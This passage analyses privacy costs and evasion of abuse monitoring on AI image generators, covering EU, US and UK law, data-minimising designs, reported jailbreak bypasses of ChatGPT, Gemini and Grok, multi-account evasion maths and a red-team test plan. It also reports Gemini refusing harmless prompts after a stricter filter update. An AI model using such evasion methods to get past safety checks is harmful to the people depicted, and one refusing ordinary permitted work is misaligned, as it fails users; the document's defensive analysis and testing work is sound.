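Prompts can be very personal. Someone might ask for a picture of their body after a mastectomy, a wedding portrait with a same-sex partner, or a banner for an outlawed political party. One prompt proves little about the user, since people ask for all sorts of pictures, but a year of prompts could reveal their health, sexuality or politics. Even without the prompts, a series of high self-harm scores linked to an account number is health information of a kind.

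Replacing names with codes protects privacy less than it seems to. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital-rights groups, argues that this "pseudonymisation" is not enough for detailed sensitive data, because advanced AI tools make it easy to identify the people in it. The paper discusses data used to correct bias in AI systems, but prompt histories have the same weakness, since people put names, places and faces in them.

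When a user uploads a holiday picture that includes a friend, the friend hasn't agreed to anything. The app, the model provider and a moderation vendor may all receive the photograph, and the friend probably doesn't know that any of them has it. This is a strong objection to keeping uploads but a weaker one to scanning them, because scanning could help stop someone from making a fake nude of the friend.

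Stored images sometimes leak. In 2025 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found an unprotected database belonging to GenNomis, a South Korean image generator. It held more than 95,000 records, including prompts and explicit pictures, some of which appeared to show children. One case doesn't establish how common such leaks are, but this one shows that they can harm the people in the pictures as well as the users.

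Courts can override a company's deletion policy, such as a 30-day limit on keeping data. In May 2025 a US judge hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would normally have deleted, including those from chats that users had erased. The order stayed in force for about four months, and the court later made OpenAI hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The preservation order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because OpenAI kept none of their outputs.

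A company might also find new uses for what it has stored. OpenAI promises not to train on API customers' data unless they opt in, but that protection depends on the terms staying the same. EDRi warns that another set of proposed EU changes, the Data Omnibus, could make it easier to reuse personal data for AI development.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after the June 2013 revelations about US surveillance. No comparable measurement of self-censorship seems to exist for image generators, but monitoring probably causes some, particularly among people exploring their sexuality or living under a hostile government.

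EU lawmakers permit voluntary scanning of private messages for child abuse, but they write in the legal text that it interferes with the privacy of all users, however legitimate its aim (reproduced in Council of the EU, *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading*, 2026).

### The case for monitoring

The main argument for voluntary scanning, given in the same text, is that it helps police identify and rescue children. When EU permission for it was about to lapse in March 2026, Europol's head, Catherine de Bolle, expressed grave concern and stressed how important the material is to criminal investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

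ROOST argues that any organisation offering AI image generation or editing will eventually face CSAM. It wants far more companies to look for it, because a small group currently files the overwhelming majority of reports while thousands of registered providers file few or none. This imbalance also makes the statistics hard to use in the privacy debate, since reports may rise or fall only because companies have started or stopped looking.

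Some abuse is visible only to the company that runs the model. OpenAI has caught people uploading abuse images and asking for detailed written descriptions of them. The public would not see those exchanges, so it could not report them.

Adults whose faces end up in fake nudes are in a similar position. They are not party to the conversation and usually learn about the picture only once it is circulating, when a removal request is too late to prevent the harm. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) notes that such content overwhelmingly affects women and has a "silencing effect" that keeps them out of public life. Women therefore censor themselves because of what unmonitored tools make possible, just as people may censor themselves because of surveillance. The rights group, which often criticises surveillance, asks for safeguards with continuous monitoring and a mandatory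 consent request before a tool depicts a real person.

Victims need privacy too. According to the EU text, confidential communication lets abused children talk safely to a trusted adult and victims talk to their lawyers. Someone might also upload a fake nude of themselves to a chatbot to ask how to get it taken down, and an operator that treats every such upload as an offence would punish the victim.

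These arguments strongly support checking every picture before delivery, but give much less support to keeping every user's history. Police need evidence from the cases that a detector has flagged and a person has confirmed, which are a tiny part of the traffic.

### What Grok added to the pressure

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. DW reports that Grok made three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, or at least 150 a minute. Tens of thousands appeared to show children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child abuse images at no fewer than 23,000.

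On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

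The Grok case strongly supports compulsory checks, but it is poor evidence for watching users more closely or retaining their data for longer. The users needed only simple text prompts, and they weren't splitting requests across accounts or spreading them over months. A competent check of the upload and the finished picture could have stopped most of these images without storing anything. In Vergnolle's view, the company had removed its guardrails or never built them, in the name of speed, edginess and market value.

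### The law in December 2026

#### The EU ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or that make CSAM (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban was part of a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS.

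Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the wording of the ban, which covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, unless that person has explicitly consented to that particular creation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A general-purpose image generator can fall under the ban even if nobody designed it to undress people. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) sets out the test for providers. The ban applies if

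- making such images is the system's intended purpose, or
- such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, and the provider lacks reasonable technical safeguards to prevent them and to correct reported misuse.

How well an operator detects adversarial prompts is therefore now a legal question. An output is probably "reproducible" if a disguised prompt produces it every time, but probably not if it appeared only once. Euronews (2026) reports that providers must take measures against users who bypass filters with clever prompts or small changes to an image.

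The law leaves open how much monitoring is "reasonable". Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design or abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards, which suggests that a company doesn't have to keep histories. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). A plain statement in the guidelines on whether checking each request separately is enough would help operators.

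EDRi and its partners acknowledge the harm but say lawmakers rushed the ban through the wrong procedure, and that European companies can still export systems that are illegal at home. Early enforcement has been weak. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban took effect. If that continues, ordinary generators will bear the burden of extra monitoring while the worst offenders ignore the ban.

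#### Can the EU order a company to watch everyone?

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, bars governments from giving "intermediary services" a general duty to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look for illegal activity. It doesn't stop companies from monitoring voluntarily or authorities from issuing specific orders.

It is less clear whether an image generator is an intermediary. The law was written for companies that carry or store other people's information. That description fits users' saved uploads fairly well but is a poor fit for pictures made by the company's own model. A stand-alone generator may therefore not be able to rely on Article 8 when a regulator asks it to check its outputs.

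Grok inside X is an easier case. Vergnolle concludes that each of its three variants is either part of X's service or a related system. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, also treats Grok as subject to the DSA. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require X to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a regulator can tell X that its safeguards are too weak. It can't order X to inspect everything its users store. In practice, requiring stronger safeguards may be hard to separate from requiring more inspection, since inspecting more is the obvious way to strengthen them.

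The AI Act doesn't resolve this tension. Under its Article 2(5), the DSA's rules on intermediaries' liability, including Article 8, continue to apply.

#### GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any operator that handles the personal data of people in the EU, whether or not the DSA also applies. Three GDPR requirements matter most for continuous monitoring.

Under the GDPR, an operator needs a legal basis for its monitoring. Most would rely on "legitimate interests", which requires that the processing be necessary and that users' rights not outweigh the operator's purpose. Necessity is a strict test, so an operator that wants to keep prompts for a year should be able to show what misuse it would miss if it kept them for only 30 days. The GDPR also requires operators to collect no more data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

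Stricter rules cover data about health, sex life, sexual orientation and political opinions. Legitimate interests alone can't justify processing this data, so the operator also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information counts as sensitive even if it reveals someone's sexual orientation only indirectly. Many stored prompts would probably count as sensitive under that ruling, and operators have no easy solution.

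Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by software if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing one picture is unlikely to have such an effect. Closing an account that someone needs for work might, and an automatic report to the police surely would. When such a decision is permitted on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can demand human review and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on that score. By the same reasoning, a moderation vendor could share responsibility when its customers automatically suspend people based on its scores.

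#### The exception for private messages

A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. From 2021, a temporary exception let messaging and webmail companies voluntarily scan for child abuse. In March 2026 the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026), and the exception expired on 3 April. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would keep scanning.

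EU governments and the Parliament then agreed on a new version, which governments approved in a written vote that ended on 23 July (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). It took effect on 31 July and runs until 3 April 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament adopted amendments to extend the temporary ePrivacy derogation*. Negotiations on a permanent law continue.

The exception covers services that let people communicate with each other. Someone who types a prompt into a generator is communicating with a machine, so most generators probably fall outside the ePrivacy rules and don't need the exception. A generator built into a messaging app could fall under those rules.

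Even so, the conditions in the final text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), are a good model for any operator. A company that uses the exception must:

- choose the least intrusive technology that is up to current standards, and assess its effect on privacy beforehand
- have a person confirm previously unknown material before reporting it
- tell users about the scanning and give them a way to complain
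- publish its false positive figures every year
- delete data as soon as it is no longer strictly necessary, and at most 12 months after detecting suspected abuse.

The exception doesn't apply to audio or to end-to-end encrypted messages. It lets software scan text for patterns that point to abuse, but only if the software can't work out what the message is about. That condition would be very awkward for image generators, because one of the better tools for catching disguised requests is a language model that checks a prompt against a written policy, which involves working out what the prompt is about.

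The European Parliament had earlier wanted a narrower rule, summarised in its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, that would have let companies look for previously unknown child sexual abuse material (CSAM) only after receiving a concrete report. If lawmakers applied such a rule to image generators, it would stop nearly all real-time detection of CSAM there, because every newly generated picture is previously unknown.

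#### United States

US federal law requires online providers to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know about it, but explicitly doesn't require them to monitor users or search for the material. Since 2024, providers have had to preserve what they report for a year, up from 90 days.

This odd combination has a constitutional basis. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, and a company that scans because the government ordered it to could count as the government's agent. Defendants could then ask courts to throw out the evidence. Voluntary scanning largely avoids this problem. But a company that does not scan will rarely have anything to report, which may help explain the silent providers that ROOST describes.

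The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request from the victim, and they must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal rules, which apply mainly to platforms where users share content. They clearly cover X, and perhaps a generator with a public gallery, but probably not one that only returns images privately to the user. Because the Act targets publication, it doesn't require anyone to check prompts.

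#### United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act, enforced by the regulator Ofcom, also focuses mainly on services where users can encounter each other's content. It requires these services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal material. Ofcom opened an inquiry into X after reports of Grok's sexualised deepfakes. In October 2026, it was also still worried about how X handles illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A month earlier, Ofcom (2026) had warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

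A stand-alone generator whose users can't share pictures with each other may fall outside much of the Act, but the criminal law applies more widely. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The police may well need the prompt and the account details to prove such a case, which gives operators another reason to keep them. The 2025 Act also gives companies more freedom to automate important decisions, provided that people can challenge the decisions and get human review.

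### Ways to collect less

An operator can reduce the privacy cost in several ways, and each of them makes some kind of detection harder.

| Design | What it protects | What detection loses |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Old requests | Attackers who spread out their attempts |
| Scoring without storing | Prompts and pictures | Comparison between requests, and evidence for appeals |
| Deleting media after computing a numerical summary | Original pictures | Human review |
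| Aggregate analysis | Content, from the provider's staff | The provider's ability to confirm a flag |
| Separate access for reviewers | Most content, from most staff | A view of what the detectors missed |

How much short retention weakens security depends on how patient attackers are. Take the earlier example in which an operator suspends an account at the third block and the filters block 21.9% of attempts. An attacker who stops after two blocks and waits until the operator deletes the record of them gets about nine attempts per retention period (2 / 0.219). Reaching the 64 attempts needed for even odds of an unsafe picture then takes seven periods, which is a week if the operator keeps records for one day and seven months if it keeps them for 30 days. Shorter retention therefore helps attackers, but it also protects heavy users from suspension over scattered false flags.

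An operator can score prompts without storing them by deleting the prompt and picture after the check and keeping only the score, time, category and account code. The operator can still count blocks and notice when an account's scores rise from one edit to the next, but can't tell whether ten blocked requests were one idea reworded ten times or ten separate ideas. If the user appeals, the reviewer has only these records to look at.

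**Deleting media after computing a summary.** Hive's method avoids keeping a collection of abuse images, but nobody can confirm what a picture showed from the list of numbers that remains. A summary can also reveal the original content. GuardT2I, the detector that translates a prompt's embedding back into ordinary language, recovered harmless prompts almost word for word. Image summaries work differently and may reveal less, but an operator should protect stored embeddings as carefully as the originals unless it has tested what someone could recover from them.

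OpenAI's Private Safety Processing uses automated software to look for misuse across many related requests without showing them to the company's staff. The content stays on the customer's systems, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer controls. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity.

This recovers much of what zero retention loses, at least in principle. But most flags for rare violations are wrong, and OpenAI's staff can't open the content to check them. They have to act on the alert alone or rely on the customer to investigate and share what it finds. An honest bank will probably do that, but a company that is itself making abusive pictures won't.

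An operator can count prompts without recording who sent them. The counts would show when a new way of disguising banned requests is spreading, so the operator could update its filters the same day, but it couldn't use them to identify which accounts to suspend.

Letting only trained staff see flagged content is sensible and takes little effort, but platforms must still look at unflagged traffic to count the attacks their detectors miss. A reasonable compromise is to give reviewers a small random sample with the account details removed. Because they would judge each picture without its history, they would still miss some attacks that unfold over several requests.

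#### Keeping only what was flagged

The EU's message-scanning rules suggest a simpler arrangement, in which the operator checks everything, deletes unflagged content immediately, and keeps flagged content until someone has resolved the case.

In the earlier example of 4 billion images a week, the first check flagged 5.8 million, so the operator would keep about one image in 700. That is much better than keeping them all for 30 days. But 97% of the kept images would be harmless, and these would disproportionately be nudes, medical pictures and other images that people least want a stranger to see. If the operator ran the second check before storing anything, it would keep about one image in 19,000. Assuming the two checks made independent errors, nearly three-quarters of those images would be forbidden.

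An operator that soon deletes unflagged requests can't catch an attack whose early steps all look harmless, because those steps are gone by the time the later ones look suspicious. Keeping numerical fingerprints of unflagged requests for a day would partly solve this problem. The operator could then connect a burst of retries from one evening, and a thief or a court would still find very little.

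## How attackers adapt, and how to test for it

Once a service starts catching people who want forbidden images, they study its refusals, write requests that look more ordinary, spread a request over several steps or accounts, or go somewhere that nobody monitors. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences for language models by adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had shown rates near zero in their original tests. Many prompt checks for image generators are also language models, so operators should expect their detectors to do worse after launch than in their own tests.

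### What a refusal gives away

Each refusal tells an attacker that something in the request was recognisable. The earlier calculation, which gave an attacker a 14% chance of an unsafe picture before the third block, assumed that attackers learn nothing from this. If u is the share of attempts that produce an unsafe picture and b is the share that the filters block, the chance of success before the third block is

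1 − (b / (b + u))³.

An attacker's chance of success depends only on the ratio of b to u. An attacker who learns enough to double u, from 1.09% to 2.18%, raises that chance from 14% to 25%. Halving b while u stays the same helps just as much, because the attacker can make twice as many attempts before the suspension.

To give attackers less information, an operator can show the same refusal message whichever check blocked the request. But the delay can also reveal which check it was. In the earlier timetable for a six-second generator, a refusal could come from the text classifier after 0.02 seconds, from the language model after 1.6, or from the final image check after 6.7. The operator can hide this by delaying every refusal to 6.7 seconds, but honest users would then wait that long to learn that they need to rephrase, and the message would give them little help in doing so.

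A reasonable compromise is to explain the first refusal promptly, and to give slower, vaguer responses only if the account keeps sending close variants of the refused prompt. Few honest users would see the vague responses. An attacker can get the more helpful explanation again by opening a new account, so even that explanation should name only a broad category.

Attackers have to experiment to learn how to evade a monitor, and those experiments leave traces. Brown and colleagues let testers with full knowledge of their monitor attack it for two months. They had built it to catch cyberattacks split across accounts, but it also caught ordinary jailbreaks because attackers reused variants of the same attack on different accounts.

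Attackers also share what they learn, sometimes in public. Shopifreaks' *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025) reports that users of a Reddit forum traded tips in 2025 for getting chatbots to undress women in photographs, until Reddit banned the forum. A safety team that reads such forums can test each new trick within hours, without affecting honest users. The ban was right, but it probably also removed an easy way for safety teams to learn about new tricks.

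### Requests that look ordinary

An attacker who suspects that a detector flags strange words will write fluent sentences instead. The image still has to show what the attacker wanted, so checking the finished image remains the best way to catch a well-disguised request.

Disguising a prompt can also make it less effective, since wording too vague for the prompt check to catch is often too vague for the generator to follow. A similar trade-off appears in attempts to copy a language model by collecting thousands of its answers and training another model on them. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, simulated such campaigns and found that those that evaded every detector gave the copy at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign did. This is less reassuring for operators of image generators, because someone making a fake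 nude needs only one picture, not thousands of useful answers.

The operator can respond by making the image check stricter and retraining the prompt check on the new disguises. If the stricter image check doubled the false positive rate from 0.14% to 0.28%, a person who makes 20 harmless images a week would get a wrong refusal about every four months instead of every eight. Most people could tolerate that, but the medical illustrators and artists who already get most of the wrong refusals would lose far more work.

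### Requests spread over several steps

In October 2026 the Guardian asked several chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok did so, but Gemini refused, saying it could not remove clothing or head coverings from photographs of real people without their consent. The tester then asked for a vaguer change to the woman's appearance, and Gemini produced a picture of her without the hijab, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026). The three chatbots' developers, OpenAI, xAI and Google, declined to comment.

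The evidence was easy to find because the conversation still contained the refused request, and the new picture showed exactly what Gemini had refused to draw. An operator could catch such cases by saving a short description of each refused request and having the image check look for a match in later pictures from the same conversation. This would also catch a user who reaches the forbidden picture through ten small edits.

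Carrying a refusal forward would make mistaken refusals last longer, though. The woman in the Guardian's test did not exist, so no one's consent was needed. Gemini had no sure way of knowing that, but a system that carried its refusal forward would have repeated the mistake. Users therefore need a way to correct such mistakes, for example by showing that the same service generated the original picture.

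Rereading the whole conversation at every turn, as the monitor for hateful picture stories did, catches more attacks, but the amount of reading grows quickly. By the end of a 20-turn storyboard, the detector has read 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 messages instead of 20. Using a running summary takes less computation, but the summary may leave out a detail needed to detect the attack.

### More accounts

Suspension works on one account at a time. Five accounts that the operator can't connect have 15 blocks between them before the last one closes, so the chance of at least one unsafe picture is

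1 − (0.219 / 0.2299)¹⁵ ≈ 52%.

The same calculation for different subjects, using OpenAI's results for the larger Images 2.5 model, gives:

| Test category | Chance of success with one account | With five unlinked accounts | Average number of accounts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 14% | 52% | 7.4 |
| Sexual | 1.7% | 8.4% | 58 |
| Violence and gore | 11% | 44% | 9.2 |
| Wrongdoing | 52% | 98% | 1.9 |

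The last column shows when it helps to make accounts harder to open. An honest user signs up once, while an attacker has to sign up again after every suspension. Suppose a phone or payment check costs the equivalent of $1 in money and effort per sign-up. An attacker would then spend about $58 (a very rough figure) for each sexual picture, but only $1.90 for a picture that helps with wrongdoing. Making sign-up more expensive therefore multiplies the effect of good filters but does little to make up for poor ones.

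*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) adds that switching between accounts may create unusual patterns that a platform can detect. Sign-up checks also shut out some honest people, but an operator can shut out fewer by requiring verification only for risky features, such as editing photographs of people.

#### Linking the accounts

If the operator could recognise all five accounts as one person's, the three-block limit would cover them together and the chance would fall back to 14%. Linking doesn't have to be perfect to help. Suppose the operator recognises each new account with probability ℓ and closes it before its first use. The chance of success across five accounts is then

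1 − 0.864 × (1 − 0.136 × (1 − ℓ))⁴.

Recognising half of the new accounts reduces the chance from 52% to 35%, and recognising 80% reduces it to 23%.

Linking new accounts to suspended ones can wrongly turn away honest people who share a device or network. If a service gets a million sign-ups a week and wrongly links one honest newcomer in 1,000 to a suspended account, it turns away about 1,000 honest people a week. Linking also requires collecting more of the device and payment data discussed in the previous section. When a service suspects a link, it is better to start the new account with slower checks than to close it.

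Attackers can hide payment and device signals, leaving platforms with only the requests themselves. Khilar tested this situation by adding simulated groups of 50 accounts that were copying a model to one million real chat messages and 17 later weeks of data. A detector that looked for accounts asking about the same things caught the undisguised groups in 86% to 100% of the later weeks. Monitors that judged each account alone caught essentially none in the development data.

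The detector struggled mainly because honest people also act in groups. Harmless accounts running a standard maths test set it off in about 80% of weeks, as often as the copying campaigns did. A similar detector on an image generator would have the same trouble with a class doing one assignment or an agency testing a slogan.

Khilar also proves a limit that no better software can remove. If an honest group that behaves exactly like the attackers appears in a share π of weeks, and the operator accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, then

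chance of catching the attackers ≤ α / π.

Suppose that classes that look like attacks appear in one week out of ten, and the operator tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks. The operator can then catch at most 10% of the attacks that look like those classes. To catch more, it needs other evidence that separates the two, such as whether the finished pictures break the rules.

Detection is harder when attackers control a realistic share of accounts. At 2.5% or less, none of Khilar's detectors was accurate with few enough false alarms to be usable. The detectors also learned to treat attacks as normal if they grew slowly during the weeks used to set the thresholds. An operator can guard against that by also comparing traffic with an older baseline, but this causes more false alarms whenever honest users follow a new trend.

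Content works much better as a supplement to other evidence. Given 30% of the attackers' accounts, Khilar's method found 96% to 100% of the full group, although this test assumed a known group size and ideal thresholds. An operator that has linked a few accounts through a payment card could use those accounts' requests to look for the rest, then have a person check the results.

### Fixing a reported bypass

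A bypass reported by the security firm Mindgard in 2026 shows how hard it is to stop an attack by blocking its wording. Mindgard told OpenAI in May that a slightly altered joke prompt made ChatGPT produce violent and sexualised pictures, and says it got an automated reply. Mindgard's researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but minor changes got around the block, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*. After press enquiries in June, OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt" and was still monitoring the problem. Mindgard said small variations still worked.

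TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) quotes Rumman Chowdhury of the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, who called the contest a "cat-and-mouse game". The phrase fits blocking one prompt at a time. But the original prompt never asked for violence or nudity, so a text detector could have learned little from it. The pictures plainly broke the rules, and a fix to the image check could have covered variants of the prompt that nobody had written yet.

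An earlier bypass had a similar history. According to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the firm found a way to make sexualised pictures of real people with ChatGPT on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but in June the researchers claimed that another method still worked and produced a new picture as evidence.

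A bypass that works on one company's product can also work on another's. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), Mindgard found in July that the joke prompt also worked on Grok. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it, but Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond to Axios. When a bypass of a rival's product becomes public, operators should assume that attackers will try it on theirs within days.

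In October, the AI security company White Circle reported that automated testing had got past safeguards at both OpenAI and Google. Software can write new prompt variants almost for free, so an operator that updates its blocklist by hand will fall steadily behind.

#### The price of a fast fix

When a platform retrains or tightens a filter quickly, attackers have to do more work because each bypass stops working sooner. But the platform also has less time to find out what else the new filter blocks. In late August 2026, users of Google's Gemini app began to complain that it was refusing harmless creative writing and even a question about document formatting. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) attributes this to an undocumented update, after which the app's average rating in Google's Play Store fell from 4.66 to 3.86. Complaints can't establish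 how often the app refused, and ratings can fall for other reasons. Still, users said the filter reacted to isolated words, as one would expect from a rule written in a hurry.

An emergency rule does much less harm if it expires. On a service that makes 4 billion images a week, a rule that wrongly blocks one in 1,000 would stop about 1.1 million harmless images in two days, or more than 200 million if the operator forgot to remove it for a year. Before the rule expires, the operator can build a narrower fix and run it silently on recent permitted requests to see how many it would refuse.

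### A test plan

Companies often test their filters on a fixed collection of prompts, as OpenAI did for Images 2.5. Such a collection is good for comparing versions of a product, but it contains only the attacks that someone had thought of when they wrote it. An operator that wants to know how it would fare against people who adapt needs several other measurements:

| Test | What to record | When |
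|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of known attacks | Share stopped, and share of similar harmless requests refused | Before every change |
| Fresh attacks, written with knowledge of the defence | Share stopped, compared with the fixed set | Monthly |
| Complete attempts by one tester | Attempts, accounts and minutes before the first forbidden picture | Monthly |
| Reported bypasses | Hours until someone reads the report, until a temporary block and until a lasting fix | Every report |
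| New variants of a fixed bypass | Share that work | One day, one month and three months after the fix |
| Outside testers | Bypasses that the operator's own staff had missed | At least twice a year |
| Sample of unflagged traffic | Forbidden pictures found | Weekly |

Fresh attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. One defence that Nasr and colleagues examined marks trusted text so that a language model gives it more weight. Standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an attack adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. With about 200 prompts each in the fixed and fresh sets, testers have a good chance of noticing a drop in recall from 90% to 80%. Once engineers have trained a detector on the fresh prompts, those prompts belong in the fixed set, and someone has to write new ones.

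#### Counting attempts properly

Testers should face the same delays and suspensions as ordinary users, because otherwise the test measures only the filters. Many testers will never succeed, so the average number of attempts among those who do is misleading. Suppose that 40 of 100 testers succeed before a change, after an average of 20 attempts. After the change, only the five most skilled succeed, after an average of eight. The average has fallen even though the defence has improved greatly. The share of testers who succeed within 10, 50 and 100 attempts is a much better measure.

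A few failures in a row mean very little, as the Grok case suggests. If a tester fails n times and the attempts are independent, the true success rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If ten variants of a bypass all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still 26%. The bound falls to 1% after 300 failures with no successes, so an operator should try about 300 new variants and see none succeed before calling a bypass fixed. Variants written by one person tend to fail for the same reason, so several people should write them, ideally with help from software.

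#### Why outsiders are worth the trouble

Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked language-model defences. The participants succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. An operator's own staff are likely to overlook the parts of the system they didn't worry about when they built it.

Outside testers need written permission so that the operator doesn't suspend them for the testing it asked for. Their accounts also need a label that keeps their requests out of the statistics on real attacks. Most importantly, a person should read their reports. Mindgard says that it received an automated reply and that new safeguards followed after journalists asked, which suggests that the time from report to fix depends as much on who reads the reports as on the software.

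Nobody should test these systems by trying to make sexual images of children. Creating such images is a crime in many countries, even when the purpose is safety. Operators have to rely on organisations with legal authority to hold the material, and on harmless tests of individual parts, such as checking whether the system recognises that a clothed person in an ordinary photograph is a child.

#### Estimating what the detectors miss

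A random sample of unflagged pictures gives the most direct estimate of misses, but the section on thresholds found that it can take 500,000 pictures to find 30 forbidden ones. Two detectors that examine different evidence offer a cheaper estimate. If one finds A forbidden images, the other finds B, and M images appear in both groups, the total is roughly

A × B / M.

Biologists use this formula to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. We can check it against OpenAI's test of Images 2.0. In instant mode, the image check caught 598 violating images, the prompt check caught 529, and 469 were in both groups. The formula gives a total of 675, close to the 685 that the grading model found.

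The formula is less accurate for the number that matters most here, the count of missed images. The two checks together caught 658 images, which gives an estimate of 17 misses, but there were 27. In thinking mode, the estimate is 52 misses, but there were 58. The estimate is too low when images that fool one detector also tend to fool the other. A skilled attacker will look for those images, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

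Using the formula on live traffic takes care, because a prompt check normally stops a request before a picture is generated. The operator would have to generate pictures from a small sample of blocked prompts, send them only to the image check and human reviewers, and delete them afterwards. The sample should exclude any request that might involve a child or a real person.

### When the number of flags falls

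The total number of flags is almost useless for tracking attackers, even when it falls. In the earlier example of 4 billion images a week, only 175,200 of 5.77 million flags were correct, so the total would fall by just 3% if every attacker left. A larger fall almost certainly comes from a change in the detector or in what honest users are making, such as fewer Halloween images after the holiday.

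Confirmed flags are more informative, but they still depend on two things:

confirmed flags = forbidden images × recall.

Suppose confirmed flags fall from 10,000 a week to 6,000. Attackers may have made 40% fewer forbidden images, or they may have made just as many while recall fell from 50% to 30%. Other evidence can help tell these apart:

| Evidence | If there are fewer attacks | If attackers have got better at evasion |
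|---|---|---|
| Fresh attacks by testers | The detector still catches as many | More get through |
| Requests scoring just below the threshold | Fall | Often rise |
| Forbidden pictures in the unflagged sample | Fall | Rise |
| Reports from victims and other users | Fall, after a delay | Stay level or rise |

The unflagged sample is the most convincing of these, but only if it is large enough. Suppose one in 200 edits to photographs of people is forbidden, and recall on those edits drops by half, from 43.8% to 21.9%. In a random sample of 30,000 unflagged edits, reviewers would find about 117 forbidden pictures instead of 84. A difference that large would be distinguishable from chance more often than not. Reviewing the sample would take 250 hours at 30 seconds a picture, which a large company can afford every month and a small one probably can't. A small company would learn more per hour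 by testing with fresh attacks.

### Does detection only move abuse elsewhere?

Someone whose prompts keep being refused can download an open model and run it on their own computer, where no operator sees the prompts. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 downloadable tools for making deepfakes of identifiable people on a single platform, according to ASIS International's *Researchers*. The tools had been downloaded almost 15 million times since 2022, and 96% of the deepfake models targeted identifiable women.

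These figures strongly suggest that a little inconvenience doesn't stop everyone. They don't measure how many people were involved, since one person can download dozens of models, or how many came after a service had refused them.

Grok's record is good evidence for the opposite view. Downloadable tools had been around for years when X's users began asking Grok to undress people, yet users made three million sexualised images with Grok in less than two weeks. Many of them had presumably never installed a model. They took part because they only had to type a sentence into an app they already had open. The episode suggests that convenience greatly increases the number of people who take part. It can't show how many would have given up after a refusal, because some may already have used other tools, and a public craze attracts people who would lose interest anyway.

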